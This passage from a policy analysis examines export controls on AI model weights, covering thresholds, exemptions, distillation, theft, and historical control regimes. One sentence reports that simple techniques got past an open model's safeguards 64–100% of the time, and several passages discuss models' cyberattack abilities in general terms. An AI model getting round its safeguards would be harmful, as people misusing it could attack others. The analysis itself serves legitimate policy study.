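The calculation assumes steady progress, but scores jump with each major release, so one unexpectedly good open model could make the control ineffective in its second month. The calculation also assumes that skill at cyberattacks rises in step with general capability. Open models are further behind on cyber tests than on general tests, so a cyber threshold should last somewhat longer than a general one. If the lag that Lee and Barry measured holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra at cyberattacks six or seven months after Astra's release.

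A threshold would also stay effective for longer if developers stopped publishing their best weights, either to earn more from remote access or because their governments told them to. Tighter chip controls could have a similar effect, since the leading open developers are Chinese and already short of computing power. Members control some of these factors, but not whether a company in a non-member state publishes its weights.

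### Exemptions for published weights in the American entry

Entry 4E091, like most control lists, exempted anything already public. When the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the entry, it knew of no open model above the compute threshold. It also judged that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being.

Under this exemption, a developer could have published a model's weights for the whole world without a licence, even though BIS would probably have refused it a licence to send the same weights to a bank in Poland. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a licence requirement, but a company that was falling behind its rivals or that made its money from cloud services might have done so.

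BIS also exempted some closed models, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert a model weaker than one they could download. To apply this exemption, an official would identify the best published model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no licence. If the estimate were 3 × 10^26, the effective threshold for closed models would triple.

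The official measures the open model by its capability but the closed model by its compute. BIS believed that closed developers had secret methods for getting more capability out of the same compute. A developer using such methods could train a model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations that was clearly better than the best open model but still exempt. The problem would get worse over time, because under the entry the estimate was not supposed to fall when training methods improved. That rule gave exporters certainty, but a closed developer using the latest methods would have kept an allowance based on older, less efficient ones.

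The benchmarks were also general, so an open model that was excellent at mathematics and translation could have ended the controls on a closed model whose main strength was breaking into networks.

A separate exemption let companies train a published model further and export the result without a licence, provided the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) BIS wanted to protect users who adapt an open model to a harmless purpose, and it described the permitted extra training as relatively small. But even the largest Chinese training runs are thought to have used less than this allowance in total.

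Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A second company uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to train it to attack networks, keeps the new weights private and sells them abroad. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the exemption applies. Nobody could download an equivalent model, so foreign availability would not be a reason to exempt it.

An entry based on tested capability can avoid most of these faults. It could exempt a closed model only if some published model does at least as well on the members' own test. Members would test models built on published weights like any others. Developers would still have an incentive to publish, but members could weaken it by requiring a test before the first release of weights for any model above the compute filter. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights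 suggests that at least a first check is feasible. But if a test found a dangerous capability, members would have to decide whether to forbid publication, a much bigger step than refusing a sale.

### The Chinese exemption

Under China's draft, a company about to publish new weights would get an automatic licence, but it would need an ordinary licence to sell the same weights privately to one foreign customer. Publishing would therefore be easier, although it gives the technology to far more people.

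ChinaTalk notes that companies can also benefit from rushing out models above the thresholds before the draft rule is final, because those models will then already be public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the promised automatic licences are not yet in force and will depend on the final catalogue and its implementing rules. A developer that doubts the promise can avoid relying on it by publishing now.

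The draft Chinese control covers source code and training methods as well as weights. Open-weight developers usually keep their training code and data-processing methods private, so the control would still restrict the export of these after a model's weights were published. A foreign company that wanted to learn how to build the next model would still need a licensed supplier, but a criminal could run the current model without one.

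If the United States revived the exemption for closed models in entry 4E091 while China licensed open releases automatically, each strong Chinese release could raise the threshold below which American companies may export freely. Chinese officials would then have considerable influence over that threshold.

### Distillation and theft

A control on weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. The rival can get these through remote access, which both entry 4E091 and the Chinese draft leave unrestricted.

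The American entry's rule for counting the compute behind distilled models had gaps. If several closed models had supplied the answers, the developer counted only the one with the largest training run. Answers that users had already posted publicly did not count. The rule only determined which models needed a licence, so it could not stop a foreign laboratory from collecting the answers. A developer in a non-member state would also have little reason to calculate the total.

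Besides limiting bulk use, a provider can close groups of accounts that appear to work together. It can also release a model to only a few trusted users at first, so that rivals cannot query it. It is unclear how much of open developers' progress comes from distillation. If a lot of it does, these precautions might keep a threshold effective for longer than stricter licensing of weights would. If most of it comes from their own research, the precautions will mainly inconvenience customers.

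Theft gives the thief the whole model at once. The lag figures exclude theft because they count only models that developers have released. A government that steals weights will probably keep them to itself, so the control would still restrict other buyers, but a criminal group might sell or publish them. BIS regarded even one diversion as an extreme risk, because a terrorist organisation could gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities and further copying would be hard to stop.

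A thief does not apply for a licence, so export controls can help only by limiting where companies store the weights and how well they guard them. Suppose each storage site has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the risks are independent. With one site the risk is 2%. With 20 sites it is

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

or about one in three. The 2% is invented, but the calculation explains why a licensing officer should care about the number of foreign copies even when every recipient is honest.

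### What a few months' delay is worth

A control that lasts six months could still be useful if people use the time well. BIS made this argument for entry 4E091. It wanted advanced weights to spread in stages, so that governments could study each generation of models and developers could prepare safeguards before the weights became widely available.

The best example so far is a company's own decision, not an export control. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards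 between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has an interest in showing that caution worked, but finding that many vulnerabilities still gave defenders a substantial head start.

Maintainers still have to fix those flaws after they are found. If they fixed 1,000 a month, half would still be unfixed when GLM-5.3 arrived.

Even a fix can help attackers at first, because open-source developers often publish it in their code before the update reaches users, and anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. A head start therefore protects users only if they install the update before attackers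 get a capable model. For flaws that defenders fix after that, developers also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Some observers thought the delay was already over by the summer. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. By Uren's account, the agencies believed that nobody could still keep these abilities from criminals and that organisations should prepare for attacks. That slightly overstated the situation in June. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model when it came out, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

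*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert expects the number of newly found vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. This suggests that extra months of restriction would help defenders, but that a few months will not be enough to repair everything.

A stronger objection to an export control is that it also keeps the model from foreign defenders. When the US Commerce Department first relaxed its June order on Mythos 5, most foreign organisations still had to wait. Foreigners did gain something from work they could not join, because when an American team fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix protects users everywhere. But no team in California is going to search a Brazilian hospital's billing software for flaws. Once an open model can find them, the hospital's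 defenders will have no head start on its attackers.

Members can reduce this drawback with a general licence that gives vetted foreign defenders remote access. A hospital can check its software through an account, without a copy of the model. The account could perhaps have fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get, but the provider would need to watch for misuse. Vetting thousands of organisations abroad takes time, however, and if it takes six months, the open model will be available before these defenders get access.

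## Revising a threshold once it is on the list

A threshold for AI models may need changing within months of its adoption, but export control regimes seldom work that fast. Governments have the most experience revising thresholds for computers. Since 1992 they have raised the performance limit on computer exports at least a dozen times, and halfway through they also had to replace the unit of measurement.

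### Computers, from MTOPS to weighted teraflops

American officials first rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a machine's design. Exporters needed a licence for any machine above the limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the table gives the limit for countries such as China and Russia. The American figures come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The later rows give most of the limits that Wassenaar members set in a new unit, weighted teraflops (WT).

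| Announced or agreed | Limit | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | United States |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | United States |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | United States |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) | United States |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | United States |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | United States |
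| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | United States |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | United States |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | Wassenaar members |
| December 2013 | 8 WT | Wassenaar members |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar members |
| December 2016 | 16 WT | Wassenaar members |
| December 2021 | 70 WT (previously 29) | Wassenaar members |

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. American computer makers pressed for the increases because they expected foreign rivals to take any sale that a licence delayed. The January 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 Itaniums was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit, so manufacturers could sell it to China without a licence.

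The limit failed because it applied to individual machines. A buyer could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. Raising the limit to 70,000 would have achieved little, since the next buyer could link more machines. Clusters were not a perfect substitute for a single machine. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a supplier's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But the necessary skills were available in China and India, and GAO called the whole system of control ineffective.

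MTOPS also gave misleading scores. Cheap processors had gained special instructions for video and sound, and counting the short calculations these performed could double a machine's apparent scientific power. MTOPS probably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and mattered more to weapons designers.

Replacing MTOPS took ten years. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had called it a poor benchmark in 1995, and by 2001 GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, all wanted to abolish it. By then Congress had written the measure into a defence act, which required the president to justify each new limit in a report 60 days in advance. President Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, but the House of Representatives rejected repeal by 217 to 207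 in May 2003. Drafters of an AI threshold should keep the test's name and the score out of any statute.

Once Washington had settled on a new unit, Wassenaar moved fairly quickly. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that the United States proposed a limit of 0.75 WT in April 2005 and that members agreed to it that December. The unit measures "adjusted peak performance" (APP):

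APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

A computer's adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT), is found by taking the number of 64-bit calculations each processor can do per second, in trillions, multiplying it by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others, and adding the results. A server with 32 non-vector processors, each doing 5 trillion calculations a second, has an APP of 0.3 × 32 × 5 = 48 WT. It would have needed a licence under the earlier limit of 29 WT but not under the present limit of 70 WT.

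Two of these servers would count as one machine of 96 WT and need a licence if they shared memory directly, but would count separately if the buyer joined them through an ordinary local network. Members had in effect stopped trying to control clusters and focused on the specialised machines that buyers could not assemble themselves. After that they could raise the limit more slowly, and it rose 93-fold between 2005 and 2021, doubling about every 29 months.

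Changing national law is now the slow part of revising a threshold. The first WT limit took about four months to get from the plenary into American regulations. The increase of December 2009 took 18 months, and the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) issued that June. The increase to 70 WT took 15 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) attributes that increase to 32-processor servers, which were about to pass the old limit while banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted more of them. Members deliberately left room for a few years' growth so that they did not have to vote every December.

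The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) still set the limit at 70 WT in December 2025. It also set a lower limit, 24 WT, for the software and technology used to develop or make computers. A British company can therefore sell a 50 WT computer abroad without a licence under this entry, but it needs one to send the buyer the know-how for making it. An AI arrangement could similarly set a lower capability threshold for training methods than for weights, because the methods would still be worth protecting after the current model had become ordinary.

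### Encryption: a limit that an exemption emptied

Governments set export controls on encryption by the length of its key, the secret number that unlocks a message. In December 1998, after pressure from the United States, Wassenaar members lifted controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits but required licences for mass-market products, such as web browsers, with keys longer than 64 bits. Five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, had found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities, and the machine would have taken about 20 months to search the same share of them.

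Software companies and privacy campaigners wanted the limits gone, and online shops and banks needed stronger encryption keys than the rules allowed. The United States freed most retail products in January 2000, and Wassenaar dropped its 64-bit limit for mass-market products that December. The 56-bit figure is still on the control lists, but it rarely affects ordinary software because of the mass-market exemption.

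The 64-bit limit lasted two years and came at the end of a longer period of restriction. American companies had sold weakened versions of their products abroad through most of the 1990s, and many servers kept supporting the weak keys long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick up-to-date browsers into using those keys. A similar problem could arise with AI if developers weakened a model's ability to find software flaws to keep it below the threshold, because their foreign customers would get a model that was worse at protecting them.

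### Intrusion software: a definition that caught the defenders

In 2013 Britain and France proposed new Wassenaar controls after reports that European companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Members agreed that December to control tools for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to take data or run an attacker's commands. They also controlled the technology for developing it. But security researchers use much the same technology. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign manufacturer often includes working attack code as proof, and sending that code abroad could now require a licence.

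American officials noticed that the entries needed care and left them out of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which promised a separate rule in September 2014. The proposal came out in May 2015, and security companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. The United States then asked Wassenaar to rewrite the text. In December 2017 members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The current British list includes both exemptions, along with one for software updates that a system's owner has authorised.

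Members took four years to correct the entry, and the American version did not take effect until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. EU countries had applied the faulty text since the end of 2014. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. The delay also left American sellers of surveillance tools free of this particular control until the American version took effect.

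Members could easily repeat the mistake with the draft AI entry, because a model that can break into hardened networks is also very useful for testing them. They could have avoided much of the trouble in 2013 by showing the text to security researchers before adopting it.

### Missiles and drones: one member rereads the rule

The missile regime's strictest controls cover systems that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Its founders chose the payload because they thought it was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. They were thinking mainly of ballistic and cruise missiles, but the rule also covers large surveillance and combat drones, such as the American Reaper, which fly slowly and return to base. Members had promised to apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of anything in this category.

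American drone makers wanted to export more, and the US government proposed that the regime treat slower drones less strictly. The members had not agreed after more than two years of talks. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. The thresholds in the regime's documents did not change. In September 2025 the United States went further and began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft.

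The delay cost American companies sales, because China is not a member and its manufacturers had sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The American solution also gave Russia, which is a member, a precedent it can cite if it wants to reinterpret a rule that restricts its own exports. An AI arrangement would face this risk whenever a member with a strong industry disliked a threshold and the procedure for changing it was too slow.

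### Chips: two limits and the cheaper way round them

The United States acted alone when it restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists slowing China's military modernisation among its purposes. The old computer measure would have been a poor measure of these chips, because it leaves out processors that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, and AI mostly uses shorter numbers.

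The new entry covered a chip only if it had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of Nvidia's next chip, followed in 2023.

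BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023, dropping the data limit and adding performance density, the computing score divided by the chip's area. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and so a density of 6.04. According to *All In*, an analysis by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, BIS set the new limit just below that, at 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into clusters, which had made the MTOPS limit ineffective.

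This rewrite took one government a year, even though it had no partners to persuade. During that year Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence, and DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Nvidia designed a new chip, the H20, to fit under the revised limits. The H20 was much slower at training but had fast memory, which helps when running a finished model. The United States did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

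An AI entry that required both a high test score and a large amount of training compute would have the same flaw as the 2022 rule, because developers would escape it by reducing whichever was easier to reduce. The 2023 rule's notification requirement is worth copying. Suppliers of certain chips just below the main limits had to notify BIS before exporting them to China, so officials could see which products companies had designed to stay under the limits. The draft AI entry requires a licence from a score of about 45%, so members could ask developers to notify them before exporting the weights of any model that scores between 35% and 45%.

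### Ways to revise an AI threshold

Members could vote on each change, delegate it to experts, or write a rule that moves the threshold automatically. They could also let the entry expire, or let one member act first and persuade the others afterwards.

| Procedure | Who gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote | States content with the present limit | The limit is out of date before the change becomes law |
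| Technical body with delegated power | States with strong testing institutes, and exporters who need quick answers | States without testers distrust its decisions |
| Number indexed to the frontier | States with the leading developers | Dangerous models leave the list when better ones appear |
| Number indexed to the best open model | Closed developers who want to export | One release can lift the control everywhere |
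| Automatic expiry | Exporters, and states that never liked the control | A member can end it by blocking renewal |
| Temporary national entry | The state that acts first | Buyers go elsewhere, or the entry becomes permanent |

An annual vote is too slow for changing a test score, though it suits decisions that members should make slowly, such as which harms to cover. If members voted in December and their laws then took 4 to 18 months to change, as American law did for computers, open developers could well have caught up before the new score applied.

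A technical body, such as a committee of the members' testing institutes, could replace leaked tasks, update the agent software and adjust the score within limits that members had set in advance. The European Commission already changes the EU list under a similar delegated power. Members would benefit from the committee's speed only if their national laws referred to its latest published score, which some constitutions may not allow.

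The committee's hardest job would be to keep the threshold at the same level of danger while changing the test. BIS had to do something like this in 2006, when it converted its other computer limits into the new unit. For a limit of 6 MTOPS, it took a chip with about that performance, the Intel 386, calculated the chip's score in the new unit and rounded up to 0.00001 WT. The AI committee could run a dozen existing models on both the old test and the new one. If models start to break into hardened networks at a score of 50% on the old tasks and 38% on the new, harder ones, the threshold should change to 38%. That would look like a tightening to anyone who read only the number, so the committee ought to publish the comparison.

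Indexing the threshold to the frontier would remove the need for meetings to revise it. The entry might cover every model within 7 points of the best one on Epoch AI's general index. If the frontier rose by 14 points a year, a model would leave the list six months after it had been the best. The number of controlled models would stay fairly steady, which would help licensing officers. But someone has to know where the frontier is, and the leading companies have unreleased models. The method would also be difficult to apply to a test on which the best models already get the top score. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on AISI's hardest range, so a better model could not score higher.

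An index tied to the best open model is easier to check, because every member can download the model and test it. The old computer limits often worked this way in practice. When BIS justified the 0.75 WT limit, it pointed to Chinese clusters that were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. But the controls then depend on one publisher's decision to release a model. That publisher may be in a non-member state, and the members could not undo the release even if they thought it was a mistake.

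Automatic expiry would deal with entries that nobody remembers to remove. In 2021 Wassenaar members deleted an entry, unchanged since 1996, on certain manufacturing processes that companies were by then using for golf clubs and cars. They also lifted controls on a family of silicone fluids after market research found that non-members had learned to make them sometime in the previous two decades. With a two-year expiry date, somebody would have had to defend those entries a dozen times. But renewal could become a formality, and under a consensus rule a single state could end a useful control by refusing to renew it.

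### The American holding category

Since 2012, the United States has had a group of temporary entries for urgent cases, known as 0Y521. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so a software entry is 0D521. BIS can list an item there before writing a permanent entry for it, and exports of the item to every country except Canada then need a licence. The entry lasts for one year, and BIS may extend it for two more if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant regime. Any further extension requires the head of BIS to decide that it is in the national interest.

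BIS used the 0Y521 category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. This was one of the first American export controls written specifically for AI, and BIS renewed it more than once while seeking international support. Mayer Brown's lawyers have suggested using 0Y521 for advanced models too, so that all developers would know which technical parameters worry the government. That would have been clearly better than the private letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which did not tell other companies this.

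A temporary entry works quickly because no other state has to agree to it. But since it doesn't bind other states, it can do little if suppliers elsewhere offer a comparable model. Its best feature is its time limit, which national controls often lack. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the EU's "500 series", which covers items that no regime had agreed to control, and SIPRI reports that a growing number of states have adopted such controls. The EU's entries contain no provision that makes them lapse if the regimes never adopt the same controls.

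### Does a moving threshold track danger?

Critics can argue that a threshold that always follows the frontier protects a commercial lead and has little to do with danger. A model that could break into a hardened network in December can still do so in June, when a better model has pushed it off the list. They would say that if the danger justified a licence in December, it still does in June. A state with no leading developer would also see a rule that always keeps the newest models from it and lets it buy only older ones.

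The history of computer export controls gives this objection some support. According to an often-repeated account, American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The 2002 limit was almost 200 times higher, though nobody claimed that designing fighters had become harmless. In the 1990s, GAO complained that officials had raised limits because computers were widely available, without saying which military uses they wanted to prevent. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the justification for the 2002 increase in similar terms, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the 0.75 WT limit did not fully meet the law's requirements either.

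A licence can only prevent the harm that a sale would add, which is almost none once an equally capable open model exists. The harm from a given capability can also fall as defenders fix the flaws that a model would have exploited. Both are good reasons to raise a threshold, and neither depends on how capable the most advanced models are. If a company in California builds a much better model but keeps it on its own servers, foreign criminals gain nothing, and that gives members no reason to lift controls on the previous model.

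This reply supports tying the index to open models rather than to the frontier. It does not fully answer the objection from states without leading developers, since the controlled models would still be mostly American, and perhaps Chinese. But those states could at least check the reason for each restriction by looking at the model's test results and whether anyone had published an equally capable model.

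Evidence about danger can also move a threshold without any change in the market. In 2015 Wassenaar members agreed to stop controlling certain seals and gaskets, which they had controlled because they expected the fluorine in them to resist heat and chemicals. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) reports that "after much testing" this turned out to be wrong. For AI models, such evidence will often support a stricter control, because better agent software can make an older model dangerous. The computer limits almost always went up, so they are no guide to lowering a threshold. A lower threshold also comes too late for weights that companies have already exported.

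### A revision clause for the draft entry

The procedures work better together than any of them does alone, because a threshold contains several decisions that go out of date at different speeds. The draft entry on hardened networks could include a clause like this:

> Only members can change the harm this entry describes, by amending the entry. Every three months, the members' testing institutes measure and publish the score on the current test that corresponds to that harm. The new score applies after 30 days. A closed model leaves the list when a published model does at least as well on the same test. Any member may list a model for up to six months even if the model scores below the threshold, but the member must show the other members its evidence. The entry lapses after two years unless members renew it.

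The six-month limit is shorter than the American one-year limit because open models have recently taken about six months to catch up at cyberattacks. A member that still wanted the control after six months would have to persuade the institutes that their test had missed something.

Exporters would want protection from sudden changes. If the threshold score fell from 50% to 45% while a company was waiting to deliver weights under a signed contract, the company would need a licence it had not expected. BIS often exempts goods that are already in transit when a rule changes, but weights take only hours to send, so that exemption would be nearly useless. Members could instead honour contracts signed before the change for perhaps 60 days. Developers would then have a reason to sign contracts quickly whenever they expected the score to fall, so the institutes would have to keep each new figure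 secret until they published it.

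## Choosing members and a way of deciding

The revision clause leaves some decisions to the members as a group, such as which harm the entry covers and whether to renew it after two years. If these decisions must be unanimous, each new member is another government that can block them. Suppose each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a proposal. Five members would adopt it 90% of the time, but 42 members, the number in the Wassenaar Arrangement, would adopt it only 43% of the time (0.98^42 = 0.43).

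Small groups can also share more intelligence and test results, since governments are more willing to show these to a few close allies. Their weakness is that they leave out some suppliers, so a buyer refused by five member states can still turn to a sixth state outside the group that is willing to sell.

Most of the supply of AI models comes from the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. A regime of only the United States and China would therefore cover more of the supply than a regime of 40 states that left China out.

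### What the older regimes achieved

Nobody can count the sales that a regime prevented, so the evidence of its effect is indirect. One good sign is that non-members copy the regimes' control lists, which SIPRI calls de facto international standards. Another is that India and Mexico, which once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them, both later joined at least one.

The missile regime helped stop the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with money from Egypt and Iraq. Members tightened controls on the European companies that supplied it, and the United States pressured Argentina. Argentina gave up the project in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. The regime was probably only part of the reason, because Argentina was also short of money.

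China was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime and had not promised to follow its limits. In 1988, a year after the regime began, American officials learned that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. China then supplied Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a shorter-range missile, and the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and again in 1993. Each time, China promised to observe the regime's limits and the United States lifted the sanctions. In 2002, China published its own control list for missile technology.

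American sanctions did more to win these promises than the regime did. The United States could also decide whether Chinese rockets launched Western satellites, a valuable business. But the regime had already written guidelines, so the two governments could go straight to arguing about whether China would follow them.

China applied to join the missile regime, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s. According to SIPRI, all three applications stalled because members still had doubts about China's exports, and China lost interest. Since 2014, countries outside the missile regime have been able to become formal adherents by promising to follow its guidelines and lists. Adherents get briefings on changes to the list and invitations to technical meetings, but no vote. By the end of 2023, only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had become adherents.

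China was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but membership did not always restrain it. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes the group as largely inactive from 1978 to 1991. In 1992 its members agreed on a stricter condition for selling reactors and fuel. Buyers other than the five recognised nuclear powers had to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

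India could not meet this condition because it had a nuclear weapons programme. The United States wanted to trade with India anyway, and in September 2008 it persuaded the group to grant an exemption. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others resisted before giving way. In return, India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

Pakistan got no exemption. Before China joined the group in 2004, it had agreed to build two reactors at Chashma, and the other members accepted those. Around 2010, China went ahead with two more at the same site, arguing that an older agreement with Pakistan covered them. It later built two larger ones near Karachi. The United States disputed China's argument, but the group had no means of stopping the sales.

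Consensus therefore protected the group's written rules better than its practice. Every member had to agree to the exemption for India, but China could build reactors in Pakistan without the others' agreement. The consensus requirement later kept India out of the group. China led the opposition to India's membership application in 2016, and India was still lobbying for admission in 2023, with American support.

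### Russia and the consensus rule

The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted Russia as a member. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the governments planning a successor to COCOM, the West's Cold War embargo group, had decided to help Russia gain access to the world market in high technology. Russia joined, which gave it a veto over the control lists.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block new control-list entries. The Arrangement does not publish individual refusals, but SIPRI reports that several major proposals have failed. Members still agree on smaller changes. In 2025, according to the Arrangement, they removed entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting because these no longer had military significance.

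The missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also include Russia, could not agree on a public statement after their plenaries in 2022 or 2023. The missile regime also appears to have failed to choose a chair for 2024–25. The Australia Group, which includes neither Russia nor China, issued a statement as usual in 2023 and added a chemical weapons ingredient to its list. This comparison favours a narrow membership only slightly, because all four regimes made small updates to their lists that year.

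Some officials wanted to remove Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks about a "Wassenaar minus one", which began at a meeting of American and European officials in January 2024. But under the consensus rule, Russia could presumably veto its own expulsion.

Members could have avoided this problem by agreeing on an exception before they needed it. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe did so in January 1992, when it allowed its members to act without a state's consent if that state had grossly violated its commitments. It suspended Yugoslavia a few months later. If the 42 members in the earlier example could overrule one objector, they would adopt a proposal 79% of the time instead of 43%, though this rule would not help against two governments that always voted together.

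Commentators have also proposed replacing the Arrangement with a new regime. SIPRI notes that none of these proposals has gained much support and that the Arrangement still gives technical experts a place to discuss new controls. However, the United States has become less active in it. In March 2025, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

### Matching controls without a regime decision

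Governments that wanted new controls began to agree privately on what to control, and each then wrote a similar rule into its national law.

The first big case was chip-making equipment. The United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, but the Netherlands and Japan made machines that Chinese factories could buy instead. Early in 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and a Dutch requirement for some of ASML's machines for printing circuits on chips followed in September. Neither rule named China as its target. Mondaq's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* treats a further Dutch rule of September 2024 as part of the same effort.

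After the American rule, Chinese companies had nine months to buy equipment from Japan and eleven to buy it from the Netherlands, and they stockpiled it. That delay was serious, but a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement would probably have failed because Russia could have vetoed it.

The United States turned this practice into a standing arrangement in September 2024, when it placed export controls on quantum computers, some chip-making tools and certain machines for printing metal parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to export these items anywhere in the world, but creates an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). If another country adopts an equivalent control on an item, American companies can export that item there without applying for a licence.

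If Japan controls a type of quantum computer in the same terms as the United States, an American manufacturer can ship one to Japan without a licence, but it needs a licence to ship one to a country without the control. Eligibility depends on the item as well as the country, so a country could qualify for quantum computers but not for chip-making tools. The US Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items. In *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), the bureau said that several like-minded countries had already announced or adopted such controls and that it expected more to follow.

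IEC needs no plenary and gives nobody a veto. Countries also have a reason to join, because their companies can then buy American goods with less paperwork. But BIS alone decides whether a foreign control is equivalent, and a government that disagrees cannot outvote it. The exception is also meant to be temporary, since American law requires the government to try to get these items listed by the relevant regime.

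The EU had more trouble because its common list was supposed to reflect what the regimes had agreed. Hogan Lovells lists seven member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that adopted national lists. These could differ in wording and coverage, so an exporter might need a licence in one EU country but not in another. Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the Commission had already called, in a January 2024 white paper, for a way to add items that some regime members were blocking.

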